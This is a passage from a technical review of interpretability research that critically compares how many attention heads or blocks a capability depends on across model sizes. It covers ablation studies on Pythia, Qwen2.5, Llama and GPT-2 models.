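(For GPT-2, the removed set was the top six heads on another measure. Three were induction heads and the other three attend to the previous token.)

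Results from these five models can't establish Xu's conclusion that the circuit grows more slowly than the number of heads. The models' head counts differ by a factor of three at most, and from Pythia-1B to Pythia-410M, the number of heads triples while the circuit grows slightly faster, from 3 heads to 11. The circuit's size also depends on the accuracy cutoff. Removing three heads from Pythia-1B left some accuracy, and reducing it to zero took 11 heads, or 8.6% of its heads. If the cutoff is zero accuracy, the two Pythia models have circuits of the same size.

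The accuracy scores are another weakness. OLMo-1B solved only 20 of the 2,000 sequences when intact, and removing random heads more than doubled that number. In Pythia-1B, removing 11 random heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36% in one draw. Eight more draws averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find the cause. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost three quarters as much damage as removing the four induction heads, so the evidence that those four are special is weak.

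These experiments also show that the heads are necessary, but not that they are enough. Induction heads depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Removing the eight strongest of these earlier heads from Pythia-1B, none of which is among the three induction heads, brought accuracy to zero too. A circuit that performs the task would therefore need both kinds of head, and probably some MLP layers.

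In a separate experiment, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word, repeating the training six times with different random seeds. The method picked out four to six heads each time, but mostly different ones. In one model, all four were in the first layer. In another, all four were in the last two layers, but removing the four first-layer heads did just as much damage. The method had therefore missed heads that the second model also relied on, so its count of four was too low.

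### The claim of a constant 17–19%

Xu also argues that a constant 17–19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work. If so, the number of specialised heads would grow in proportion to the total. Xu ranked the heads by how much their output varied with the input over the course of training, took the top of the list, and counted those with a recognisable attention pattern.

| Model | Heads examined | Heads with a recognisable pattern | Share of all heads |
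|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 30 of 144 | 28 | 19.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 30 of 144 | 27 | 18.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 80 of 384 | 65 | 16.9% |

The method almost guarantees this result. Xu examined 20.8% of the heads in every model, so the share identified as specialised could not exceed 20.8%. It was slightly lower because most, but not all, of the examined heads had a recognisable pattern. The unexamined heads could include many more specialised ones. The three models also differ only 3.3-fold in parameters, not 8-fold as the paper says.

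A second method avoids the fixed cutoff by counting heads that attend to the induction target more than to nearly all randomly chosen positions. The share of such heads was 18.1% in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M, which Xu takes as independent confirmation. But it was 25.8% in Pythia-1B, 4.7% in OLMo-1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu accepts that the share is not universal and suggests that it is constant within a model family at similar sizes. The Pythia-1B figure shows that it is not constant across the whole Pythia family, so the evidence for a constant share comes from only two models.

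### Which heads two tasks share

Older work on GPT-2 suggests that larger models have more heads that can do the same job. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect-object task with questions about the colour of one of three listed objects. Both tasks require the model to copy the right word from several candidates. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

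For larger models, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the indirect-object task and the ten with the largest on the colour task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for the indirect-object task also acted as copying heads on the colour task, though they ranked below its top ten. They suggest that larger models have more paths to an answer, which makes two tasks less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

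This fits Tigges and colleagues' observation that more heads take on the same role. But it is weak evidence for a trend, because the figure for GPT-2 Medium follows a different rule and the other two come from a preliminary analysis. A fixed list of ten heads is also a smaller share of a larger model. If thirty heads can copy and their effects are similar, small differences between tasks determine which ten rank highest.

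Merullo and colleagues also found heads in GPT-2 Medium that gather information about the question. They compare these to heads that Lieberum and colleagues described in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of multiple-choice answering in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. So similar types of head can appear in models of very different sizes, but we can't infer from this how many each model needs.

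### Harder tasks

Nearly all of the evidence for a rising count and a falling share comes from tasks that small models already do well. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks for that reason, and every model except Pythia-70M performed about equally well by the end of training. When a larger model does a task no better than a smaller one, its extra components don't necessarily do anything new. On a task that only larger models can do, the extra components may perform steps that smaller models lack. The count could then rise much faster, and the share might not fall. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may show different trends.

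Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a harder task, in which the model labels a new sentence after seeing up to twelve labeled ones. The labels are made up, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They kept selected heads of Qwen3-4B intact and replaced the output of all other heads at the last position with output from similar prompts. The score was the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

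With only 79 of its 1,152 heads (7%) kept, the model achieved 49% or 59% of its normal score, depending on the type of label. With a random set of similar size, it achieved at most 14%. With 189 heads (16%), it scored higher than when intact, because some of the heads left out normally make the right answer less likely. In two 3-billion-parameter models from other families, sets of 122 and 163 heads performed at least as well as the intact models.

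These counts are far higher than the 3 to 11 heads in Xu's induction circuits, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The set of 189 is not the smallest possible, since Gao and Gao added 110 of its heads to handle labels that are real words. But the test left the heads at all earlier positions intact, including those that link each label to its sentence, so it covers only part of the computation. The result also depended heavily on what replaced the other heads' outputs. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the selected heads did no better than random ones.

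The large number of heads does not seem to be just redundancy. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a score of more than 1 nat needs several of them. Gao and Gao also removed 17 of the 20 heads that read the labels and multiplied the output of the other three by four. This recovered about half of the loss for one type of label and almost none for the other, so the 17 heads must supply information that the other three lack.

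Gao and Gao found the same types of head in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within one family. In another family, OLMo-2, the 1-billion-parameter model never develops the heads that read the labels and never learns the task, so a trend in circuit size for this task in that family would have to start with a larger model.

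## How few heads must be removed to break a capability in larger models

Breaking an ability may require removing more heads than the model needs to perform it, because spare heads can take over. Bair and colleagues zeroed five attention heads in each of six models and conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly. Venkatesh kept removing heads until 80% of the performance was gone and concludes that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size. Each study's own figures only weakly support its conclusion.

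### Five heads in six models

Bair and colleagues tested three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions, on solving maths problems (GSM8K), writing short programs (MBPP), swearing on request and rhyming. For each ability, they ran their compressed-sensing search with three random seeds and removed the five heads it ranked highest.

The table gives the average loss in percentage points, with the standard deviation over seeds. The figures in brackets, calculated for this report, give the share of the intact model's score that was lost. Swearing needs no bracketed figure because the intact model scores 100 by definition.

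| Model | Heads | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 512 | 22.8 ± 6.9 (69%) | 6.9 ± 1.1 (21%) | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 (79%) |
| Llama 3B | 672 | 40.8 ± 6.5 (62%) | 10.4 ± 5.9 (23%) | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 (30%) |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 ± 6.8 (52%) | 11.7 ± 3.8 (20%) | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 (28%) |
| Qwen 3B | 576 | 31.7 ± 9.2 (50%) | 49.0 ± 4.3 (91%) | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 (60%) |
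| Qwen 7B | 784 | 60.5 ± 4.4 (73%) | 34.9 ± 4.1 (93%) | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 (71%) |
| Qwen 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 ± 4.7 (51%) | 36.0 ± 0.0 (100%) | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 (53%) |

(The head count for Qwen 3B comes from Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*. The earlier paper gives 32 layers and 512 heads, but its own lists include heads in layers 32 and 33, which a 32-layer model numbered from 0 doesn't have.)

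The claim about size appears to have its best support in the Llama family's maths results, but only when the loss is measured in points. That loss rises from 22.8 points in the 1B model to about 41 in the other two. As a share of the intact score, it falls from 69% to 52%, because the 1B model solved only 32.9% of the problems before ablation. In the Qwen family, the loss on maths rises and then falls as the models get larger, by either measure.

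The other abilities don't show whether the loss generally grows or shrinks with model size. Four abilities in two model families give eight series to compare. The loss in points rises with every increase in model size in two series (code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen) and falls with every increase in one (rhyming in Llama). As a share, the loss rises throughout only for code in Qwen and falls throughout for maths and rhyming in Llama. Between the smallest and largest models of each family, the share rises in four series and falls in four.

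Some of these differences are well within the error. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, and the standard deviations for Qwen 7B and 14B are about 30 points. These deviations come only from repeated searches of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would differ for another model of the same size.

The intact Qwen 14B model solved 45.8% of the GSM8K problems, while the intact 7B model solved 82.6% and the 3B model 63.5%. The largest model is unlikely to be the worst at grade-school maths, so many of its answers were probably marked wrong for another reason, such as their format. On MBPP, the intact Qwen scores fall from 53.6% to 36.0% as size increases. Nguyen and colleagues measured 60.4% on MBPP for the same 3B model, so differences in testing set-up can change a baseline score by several points.

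The search may also have worked less well in the largest model. For maths in Qwen 14B, each run removed 5% of the heads, or 96, compared with about 16 in Qwen 7B. Removing more heads at once makes it harder to tell which one caused the damage. If the search misses an important head, the ability looks less localised than it is.

### The limits of a fixed number

Five heads are 1% of the heads in Llama 1B, 0.5% in Llama 8B and 0.3% in Qwen 14B. Removing them eliminates 69% of the maths score in Llama 1B and 52% in Llama 8B, so the loss falls by less than half even though the share of heads removed halves. One could therefore call maths ability less concentrated in the larger Llama model, because removing the same number of heads does less damage, or more concentrated, because removing each percent of the heads does more.

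Removing five heads also often leaves much of the ability in place. In one series of removals in Llama 8B, removing the first maths head lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points, from 78.5%. Removing the next four lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. Each head after the second therefore lowered the score more than the one before it, although Bair and colleagues justify stopping at five by saying that further heads bring diminishing returns.

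The figures for Llama 8B give a rough count of the heads that must be removed to cut a capability's score by 80%. For swearing the count is one, because a single head accounts for 82% of the score. Removing the five heads found by greedy search cuts the rhyming score by 91%, so that count is at most five. Removing five greedily chosen heads cuts the maths score by 71% and the code score by 34%, so greedy search would need more than five for each. The count therefore varies a lot between capabilities in one model, and nobody has published the same greedy figures for the other five models.

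Experiments on induction show that a short list of heads can miss part of a mechanism. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to sort its heads into groups that are well placed to pass information to each other. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Replacing the outputs of those five with their averages destroyed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, and replacing the outputs of all 30 destroyed 94.7%. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%. The other 25 heads had almost no effect individually, so Wang describes them as redundant machinery.

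Xu similarly found that removing six heads from Pythia-410M lowered induction accuracy by 43%, while removing 11 better-targeted heads lowered it by 100%. One of the 11 mainly attends to the first token, but removing it alone halved the accuracy. A researcher who stopped after the first six might have concluded that induction was weakly localised in this model.

### Heads that serve two tests of one ability

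The best evidence for a change with model size comes from removing heads found with one benchmark and testing the models on another. Bair and colleagues removed the heads they had found with GSM8K and tested the Llama models on Arithmetic, a set of short sums. They did the same with the heads found on MBPP, using HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

| Model | Loss on Arithmetic without the GSM8K heads | Loss on HumanEval without the MBPP heads |
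|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2.0 of 51.7 points | 2.0 of 31.1 points |
| Llama 3B | 53.6 of 68.3 points | 4.0 of 51.2 points |
| Llama 8B | 60.2 of 85.3 points | about 16 of 68.3 points |

In each of the 3B and 8B models, separate searches on the two maths tests also found two of the same heads, but in the 1B model the two lists of five heads had none in common. The larger models therefore seem to have heads that are used for calculation in general, while each head found in the 1B model matters for only one of the tests.

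This supports a weaker claim than the original one, because two tests can depend on the same heads without either depending on fewer heads. For maths, the whole change also happens between 1B and 3B, and a poor search in the 1B model could produce the same result. The paper reports no such comparison for Qwen.

### Universal heads

In five of the six models, the search also found heads whose removal damages many unrelated tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and exclude them from the lists of task-specific heads. They found four in Llama 1B, three each in Llama 3B and 8B, and one each in Qwen 7B and 14B, all in the first two layers.

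Removing head 29 of layer 1 from Llama 8B lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2%, and the scores on Arithmetic, MBPP and HumanEval to zero. The swearing and rhyming scores hardly changed. On maths problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP it wrote the same function for finding prime numbers whatever the question, and on HumanEval it produced strings of backticks. On multiple-choice questions it gave every option an extremely low probability.

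Excluding universal heads greatly changes any removal count. In each of the three Llama models, removing one universal head from layer 1 cuts the GSM8K score by at least 95%. If universal heads are included, the removal count to 80% for maths is therefore one at every size. If they are excluded, it is more than five in Llama 8B, at least for the heads that the searches found.

The division between universal and task-specific heads is also somewhat unclear. Bair and colleagues check that a set of heads is task-specific by measuring how much removing it lowers scores on four general benchmarks, all multiple-choice. But removing the universal head in Qwen 7B, head 3 of layer 0, lowered the average on those benchmarks by only 5.1 points, while it lowered maths by 40.5 and code by 43.5. A head that the model needs for writing long answers could therefore pass as task-specific.

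This matters most for Qwen 7B, whose average loss of 60.5 points on GSM8K is the largest of the six models. Three of the five heads listed for it are in layer 0, one of them in the same key-value group as the universal head, and a fourth is in layer 1. Removing the five heads lowered scores on the general benchmarks by only 1.0 point, but the paper doesn't report the effect on code. The heads may be specific to maths or support all extended writing.

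One possible cause is that zeroing removes a constant that later layers rely on. Head 31 of layer 0, a universal head in Llama 8B, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, so its output is probably similar on every input. In that case, mean-ablation would do much less damage than zeroing. Bair and colleagues compared the two methods only for this model's maths heads, where the average loss was 40.6 points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean-ablation. The maths heads clearly do more than supply a constant, but whether the universal heads do is still an open question.

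In *Focusing on Language* (2025), removing the heads that ranked highly for every language tested lowered the quality of summaries by an average of 12.3 points in Aya-23-8B and 19.2 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the models sometimes produced repetitive or nonsensical text. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The high-ranking heads made up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama, but a high rank meant the top 4% in Aya and the top 19% in Llama, so these percentages don't show an effect of model size.

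### Multiple-choice heads in small models

One result contradicts the idea that larger models are more localised. Bair and colleagues also used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing gives 25%. In Llama 3B, removing only head 14 of layer 0 lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores also fell to about 25%, as did the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing only head 16 of the same layer had nearly the same effect, as did removing a single head in Llama 1B. Maths, code and most other abilities stayed almost intact.

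In Llama 8B, removing five heads lowered the three WMDP scores by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points, and Bair and colleagues found no comparable multiple-choice head. They suggest that small models rely on shared heads for the format of the questions, while heads for particular kinds of knowledge may emerge only in larger models. The data fit the first claim but give little support to the second, since the heads they found in the 8B model barely affect the scores.

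However, the 8B model does have heads for multiple choice. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU. One of the two heads gathers each answer option into a single token position, and the other uses those positions to select the right option. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%.

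In the full model, the same heads matter much less. Bick and colleagues tested it on looking up a number in a list of 20 word-number pairs. The intact model's accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 76% without the first head and 62% without the second. The second is head 24 of layer 17, whose removal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Keng and Sun's five-option definition task by 6.49 points.

The number of heads that must be removed to break the ability to answer these questions rises from one in the 1B and 3B models to more than five in the 8B model. This is likely because the 8B model has other heads that can largely compensate for the removed ones.

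### Removal counts in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh directly measured how many heads must be removed to break a capability in three Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The three tasks were naming the indirect object, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is".

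For the indirect-object task, Venkatesh ranked heads by the effect of removing each one on 20 sentences, then removed the heads cumulatively on 500. For induction, Venkatesh ranked heads by how strongly each one attends to the right token. The factual test had two versions, one with every fact that the tested model answered correctly and one with only the facts that all three models in its family answered correctly.

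| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

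The counts are lower in Qwen on every task. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which every query head in a group reads its values from the same key-value head, so removing that key-value head disables the whole group. In multi-head attention, each query head has its own key-value head. Most large models now share keys and values within groups to save memory, so if this explanation is right, they may be easier to study than their size suggests.

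The effect of size within each family is less clear. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, the count for induction rises from 22 to 28, but the share of heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. In Qwen, the count rises from 2 to 6 and then stays there. (Pythia-160M failed the induction task altogether. That is surprising, since it got at least 95% of the copying prompts right in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and it suggests a problem with the prompts.)

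For facts in Pythia, the trend depends on which facts are tested. Between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, the count rises from 50 to 93 on the shared facts but falls from 36 to 4 on the facts each model knew. Venkatesh attributes this to the larger model's own list containing harder facts. Removing layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B reportedly destroys all accuracy on the facts that model knew, while removing any single layer destroys no more than 30% on the shared facts. These two results are hard to reconcile because the shared facts are a subset of the facts the model knew. Both can be true only if the two tests scored answers differently.

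The paper also gives conflicting removal counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The count is one in its table and in one sentence of the text, but eight in another sentence of the same paragraph. The paper uses the count of eight to claim a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. If the correct count is one, only the location of the top head changes, and the count stays the same.

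Eight is the more plausible figure. The intact 0.5B model recalled 267 of 493 facts, or 54%, and removing layers 0 and 4 together left 12.7%. If 12.7% is raw accuracy, the model lost 77% of its original accuracy. Removing a single head is unlikely to do more damage than removing two whole layers of heads, one of which contains the top head.

### The unit behind the counts

Each removal disables more query heads in Qwen than in Pythia. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head also ablates all the query heads that share it. The rankings also show this, since the five top-ranked heads for the indirect-object task in each Qwen model are adjacent and belong to a single key-value group. One removal therefore appears to disable six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two models.

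Counted in query heads, the comparison on the indirect-object task is reversed. Qwen2.5-1.5B loses its performance when six query heads stop working, and Pythia-1.4B when two do. As a share of removable units, this is one of 56 (1.8%) for Qwen and two of 384 (0.5%) for Pythia. For induction, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B silence 6 to 36 query heads, depending on how many of the removed heads belong to the same group. Breaking induction in Pythia-1.4B requires removing 22 query heads, which is within that range.

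Factual recall still shows a large gap after this correction, with six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 36 or 50 in Pythia-1.4B. That gap is the main evidence for the argument about grouped-query attention, but it has other possible explanations. The families differ in training data, vocabulary and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts also differed, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen, and the shared lists contained 84 facts for one family and 230 for the other. Isolating the effect of attention design would require two models that differ only in that design.

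The experiments by Bair and colleagues also count against the idea that sharing keys and values by itself makes an ability depend on one or two query heads. All six of their models use grouped-query attention, but abilities often survived the removal of five query heads.

### A task circuit or a general breakdown

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive heads for both the indirect object and factual recall are in layer 0, and in each model they belong to the same key-value group. In the 1.5B model, head 6 ranks first on both tasks. In the 7B model, head 1 ranks first for the indirect object and head 0 for facts, and heads 0 to 6 share one key-value head.

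Head 3 of layer 0, the universal head that Bair and colleagues found in Qwen 7B, is also in this group, so removing the shared key-value head disables it and six others. The two tasks have little in common, since one requires tracking names in a sentence and the other recalling that Paris is the capital of France. It is reasonable to infer that the removal damages something both tasks need, such as the early processing of the text, though nobody has tested this. The removal count of one would then measure how easily the model breaks down in general.

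The controls don't exclude this, because none of them removed another key-value head from layer 0. For the indirect-object task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. For facts, the control removals were in other layers. The 1.5B model has only two key-value heads per layer, so taking out one removes half of its first attention layer. In GPT-2 small, Huang found that removing the top-ranked heads, most of them in the first two layers, did much of the same damage on an unrelated task.

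The size of the damage is also hard to interpret. In the intact Qwen2.5-0.5B, the right name's logit was only 0.389 higher than the wrong name's, compared with 2.57 in the experiments by Gong and colleagues on GPT-2 small. A fairly small disturbance could remove 80% of this margin. Early processing can't explain the damage in Qwen2.5-0.5B, because the top head is in the last layer.

Two observations suggest that the damage is more specific than a general breakdown. First, the removal gave the 1.5B model a clear preference for the wrong name, whereas a model that had lost all information about the names should have almost no preference. But the wrong name occurs twice in these sentences, and heads that copy repeated words could favour it once the rest of the mechanism fails. Second, removing head 3 alone from the 7B model barely lowered its scores on general benchmarks, so the model doesn't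 need that head for everything. Removing the head's whole group may do much more harm.

Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same removal would do much to show whether the model needs this head for every ability or only for particular ones. So would removing the other key-value heads in layer 0. Venkatesh found that the same head dominated in Qwen on both lists of facts, while the top head in Pythia changed, and suggests that stable circuits like Qwen's would suit safety monitoring. But a head needed for every ability would be just as stable, and monitoring it would reveal little about any particular one.

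### Larger sets of heads and units

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, a measure derived from Shapley values, and zeroed them from either end of the ranking. It tested a 3B and a 7B model on two tasks, one on string literals and one on end-of-line tokens. Removing a few heads raised accuracy, but removing many more made it collapse. For heads with positive values, the collapse came at about 200 heads on the first task and 400 on the second, in both models. For heads with negative values, it came at about 100 and 200 in the 3B model and at about twice that in the 7B model. These numbers are much higher than Venkatesh's, probably in part because the ranking doesn't put the most damaging heads first.

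Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads whose removal improves accuracy. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, they chose up to three heads on one set of examples and tested the removal on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. Because the models are all about the same size, the results can't show whether such heads become more common as models grow. They do contradict an assumption behind removal counts, that every removal brings the ability closer to failure.

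Removing a fixed share of the model is a useful alternative to removing a fixed number of heads. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions in 20 models from four families. The researchers zeroed individual values in each block's output instead of whole heads. They removed at most 1% of these values, choosing those that responded most differently to stories about mental states and to control stories. The damage did not differ reliably between three size groups, with models of up to 8, 32 and 72 billion parameters. If the same share does the same damage at every size, the number of values involved grows with the model. However, the uncertainty intervals were wide enough to hide a moderate trend in either direction.

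Earlier pruning experiments on Meta's OPT and Galactica models give a slight hint that larger models are more modular. The experiments removed the MLP neurons and attention units that were more active on computer code than on other text, then measured how much coding suffered relative to everything else. The damage was slightly more selective in the larger models. Separating Python from other programming languages was nearly impossible in the smallest models and somewhat easier in larger ones. But selective damage doesn't show how many components an ability depends on, because an ability can become easier to separate from others while spreading over more of the model.

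## Why measured concentration changes with model size, and how to tell the causes apart

A rising component count or a falling component share can reflect a change in how larger models work, or only a change in what ablation detects. The table lists eight plausible causes, several of which probably operate at once, and shows how each would change the results as models grow.

| Cause | Component count | Component share |
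|---|---|---|
| The same work divided among more components | Rises in proportion to the number of components | Stays the same |
| Smaller steps in deeper models | Rises or falls | Stays about the same or falls |
| More redundancy | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |
| Effects close to measurement noise | Rises towards half of all components | Moves towards 50% |
| Greater specialisation | Stays the same or falls | Falls |
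| Shared key-value heads | Depends on the size of the groups | Depends on the size of the groups |
| Less training relative to size | Higher than after longer training | Higher than after longer training |
| A task that is easier for larger models | Usually falls if the score is accuracy | Falls if the score is accuracy |

(The row on noise assumes that the count uses absolute values.)

Much of the evidence concerns whole blocks, which most papers call "layers". Removing one block removes two components, an attention layer and an MLP layer.

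### The same work divided among more components

Suppose a 12-block model uses three of its blocks to recall facts, and a 24-block model uses six, each contributing half as much. The count doubles and the share of blocks stays at 25%, although the larger model does nothing new.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs that the larger of two Qwen2.5 models spreads the same work over more blocks. The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 blocks, and the larger has 14 billion and 48. For every pair of blocks, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The predictions were best between blocks at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the larger model had finished the same work by block 28 and then done something new, the predictions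 would have been best between blocks with the same number, and the last 20 blocks would have been hard to predict.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the cosine similarity between each block's output and the residual stream. They called the depth where it turns from negative to positive the "effective depth". They took this as the point where blocks stop erasing what is in the stream and start strengthening it. These are their figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K maths problems.

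| Model | Blocks | Effective depth | Share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 7B | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 14B | 48 | 32 | 69% |
| 32B | 64 | 46 | 73% |

The 7B model is much wider than the 1.5B model but has the same number of blocks, and the turning point is in the same place. In the deeper models it comes later, roughly in proportion to depth. This fits the idea of a stretched computation. The turning point doesn't give a component count, though, because a task may need only a few of the blocks before it. The measure is also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A version based on intermediate predictions put the effective depth of one 1.5B model at 1 on GSM8K and at 24 on harder maths problems.

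Changing depth and width separately would test whether division of work explains the trend. If it does, the number of attention and MLP layers behind a capability should rise with the number of blocks and hardly change with width. In the matched Pythia pairs, circuit size on a copying task varied with the number of heads rather than the number of parameters, which supports this explanation.

### Smaller steps in deeper models

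Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each block of the Pythia models turns the residual stream. The first and last blocks turned it by nearly 90 degrees in models of every depth. The blocks in between made small turns of similar size, and the average turn shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

Liu and colleagues think the middle blocks act like a panel of estimators whose errors partly cancel. If each of $\ell$ blocks adds an independent error of size $1/\ell$, the total error is about $\sqrt{\ell} \times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the prediction loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as $1/\ell$. To test this, they fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models with

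$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-p} + B\,\ell^{-q} + C\,D^{-r}$$

where $m$ is the width, $D$ is the amount of training data, $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants. The depth exponent $q$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the predicted 1. If the blocks instead traced a smooth path in ever finer steps, a fully trained model should have an exponent of about 3. Liu and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could also give an exponent near 1.

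They also allow for different groups of blocks doing different jobs. In Pythia-12B, one group seems to retrieve information about a subject, and a later group extracts the answer. Extra depth would then enlarge every group in proportion, which would again keep the share constant.

Smaller steps can make a capability look either more spread out or more concentrated, depending on how the score responds to them. Suppose that in a 12-block model the first and last blocks have effects of 3 each, and the ten middle blocks have effects of 0.4 each. The count to 80% is 7 blocks, or 58% of them. A 22-block model has twice as many middle blocks, each taking a step half as large. If effects shrink in proportion to the steps, the middle blocks have effects of 0.2 each, and the count rises to 12, or 55%. If effects shrink with the square of the steps, as the prediction loss does near its minimum, the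 middle blocks have effects of 0.1 each. The count then falls to 6, or 27%, because the first and last blocks make up most of the total effect.

Removing equal fractions of the depth instead of equal numbers of blocks isolates this cause. For example, one can remove one middle block of 12 and two neighbouring middle blocks of 24. If the damage is the same, the deeper model only spreads the same work over more blocks.

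Neighbouring blocks need to be removed together because each may compensate for the loss of the other. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested this in LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K score when an algorithm chose eight non-adjacent blocks to skip, but only 40% when the algorithm could choose consecutive blocks. Skipping six to eight evenly spaced or random blocks also did a lot of damage, so the choice of blocks matters as well as their spacing.

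### Redundancy and the block-removal experiments

Language models tolerate the loss of most single blocks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first block was crucial, and that removing any other barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed many blocks at once, without any retraining. They scored each block by how much it changes the residual stream,

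$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the stream before block $i$ and $x_{i+1}$ is the stream after it, and removed the blocks with the lowest scores. The table gives results before and after for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and XSum, a test of writing summaries.

| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | XSum |
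|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(For Llama-2-13B, the paper's text gives an MMLU score of 52.2 after removing 10 of the 40 blocks.)

In both families, the larger model kept most of its ability to write summaries, while the smaller one lost nearly all of it. The two sizes hardly differed on MMLU. Testing Llama-2-7B on MMLU alone would therefore have made more than a quarter of the model look redundant.

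Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whichever run of consecutive blocks had the most similar input and output, then used a little fine-tuning to repair the damage. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell suddenly to chance after they had removed 45–55% of the blocks in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Fine-tuning can let the remaining blocks take over the functions of the removed ones, but here it raised MMLU scores only modestly. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) fell as soon as any blocks were removed.

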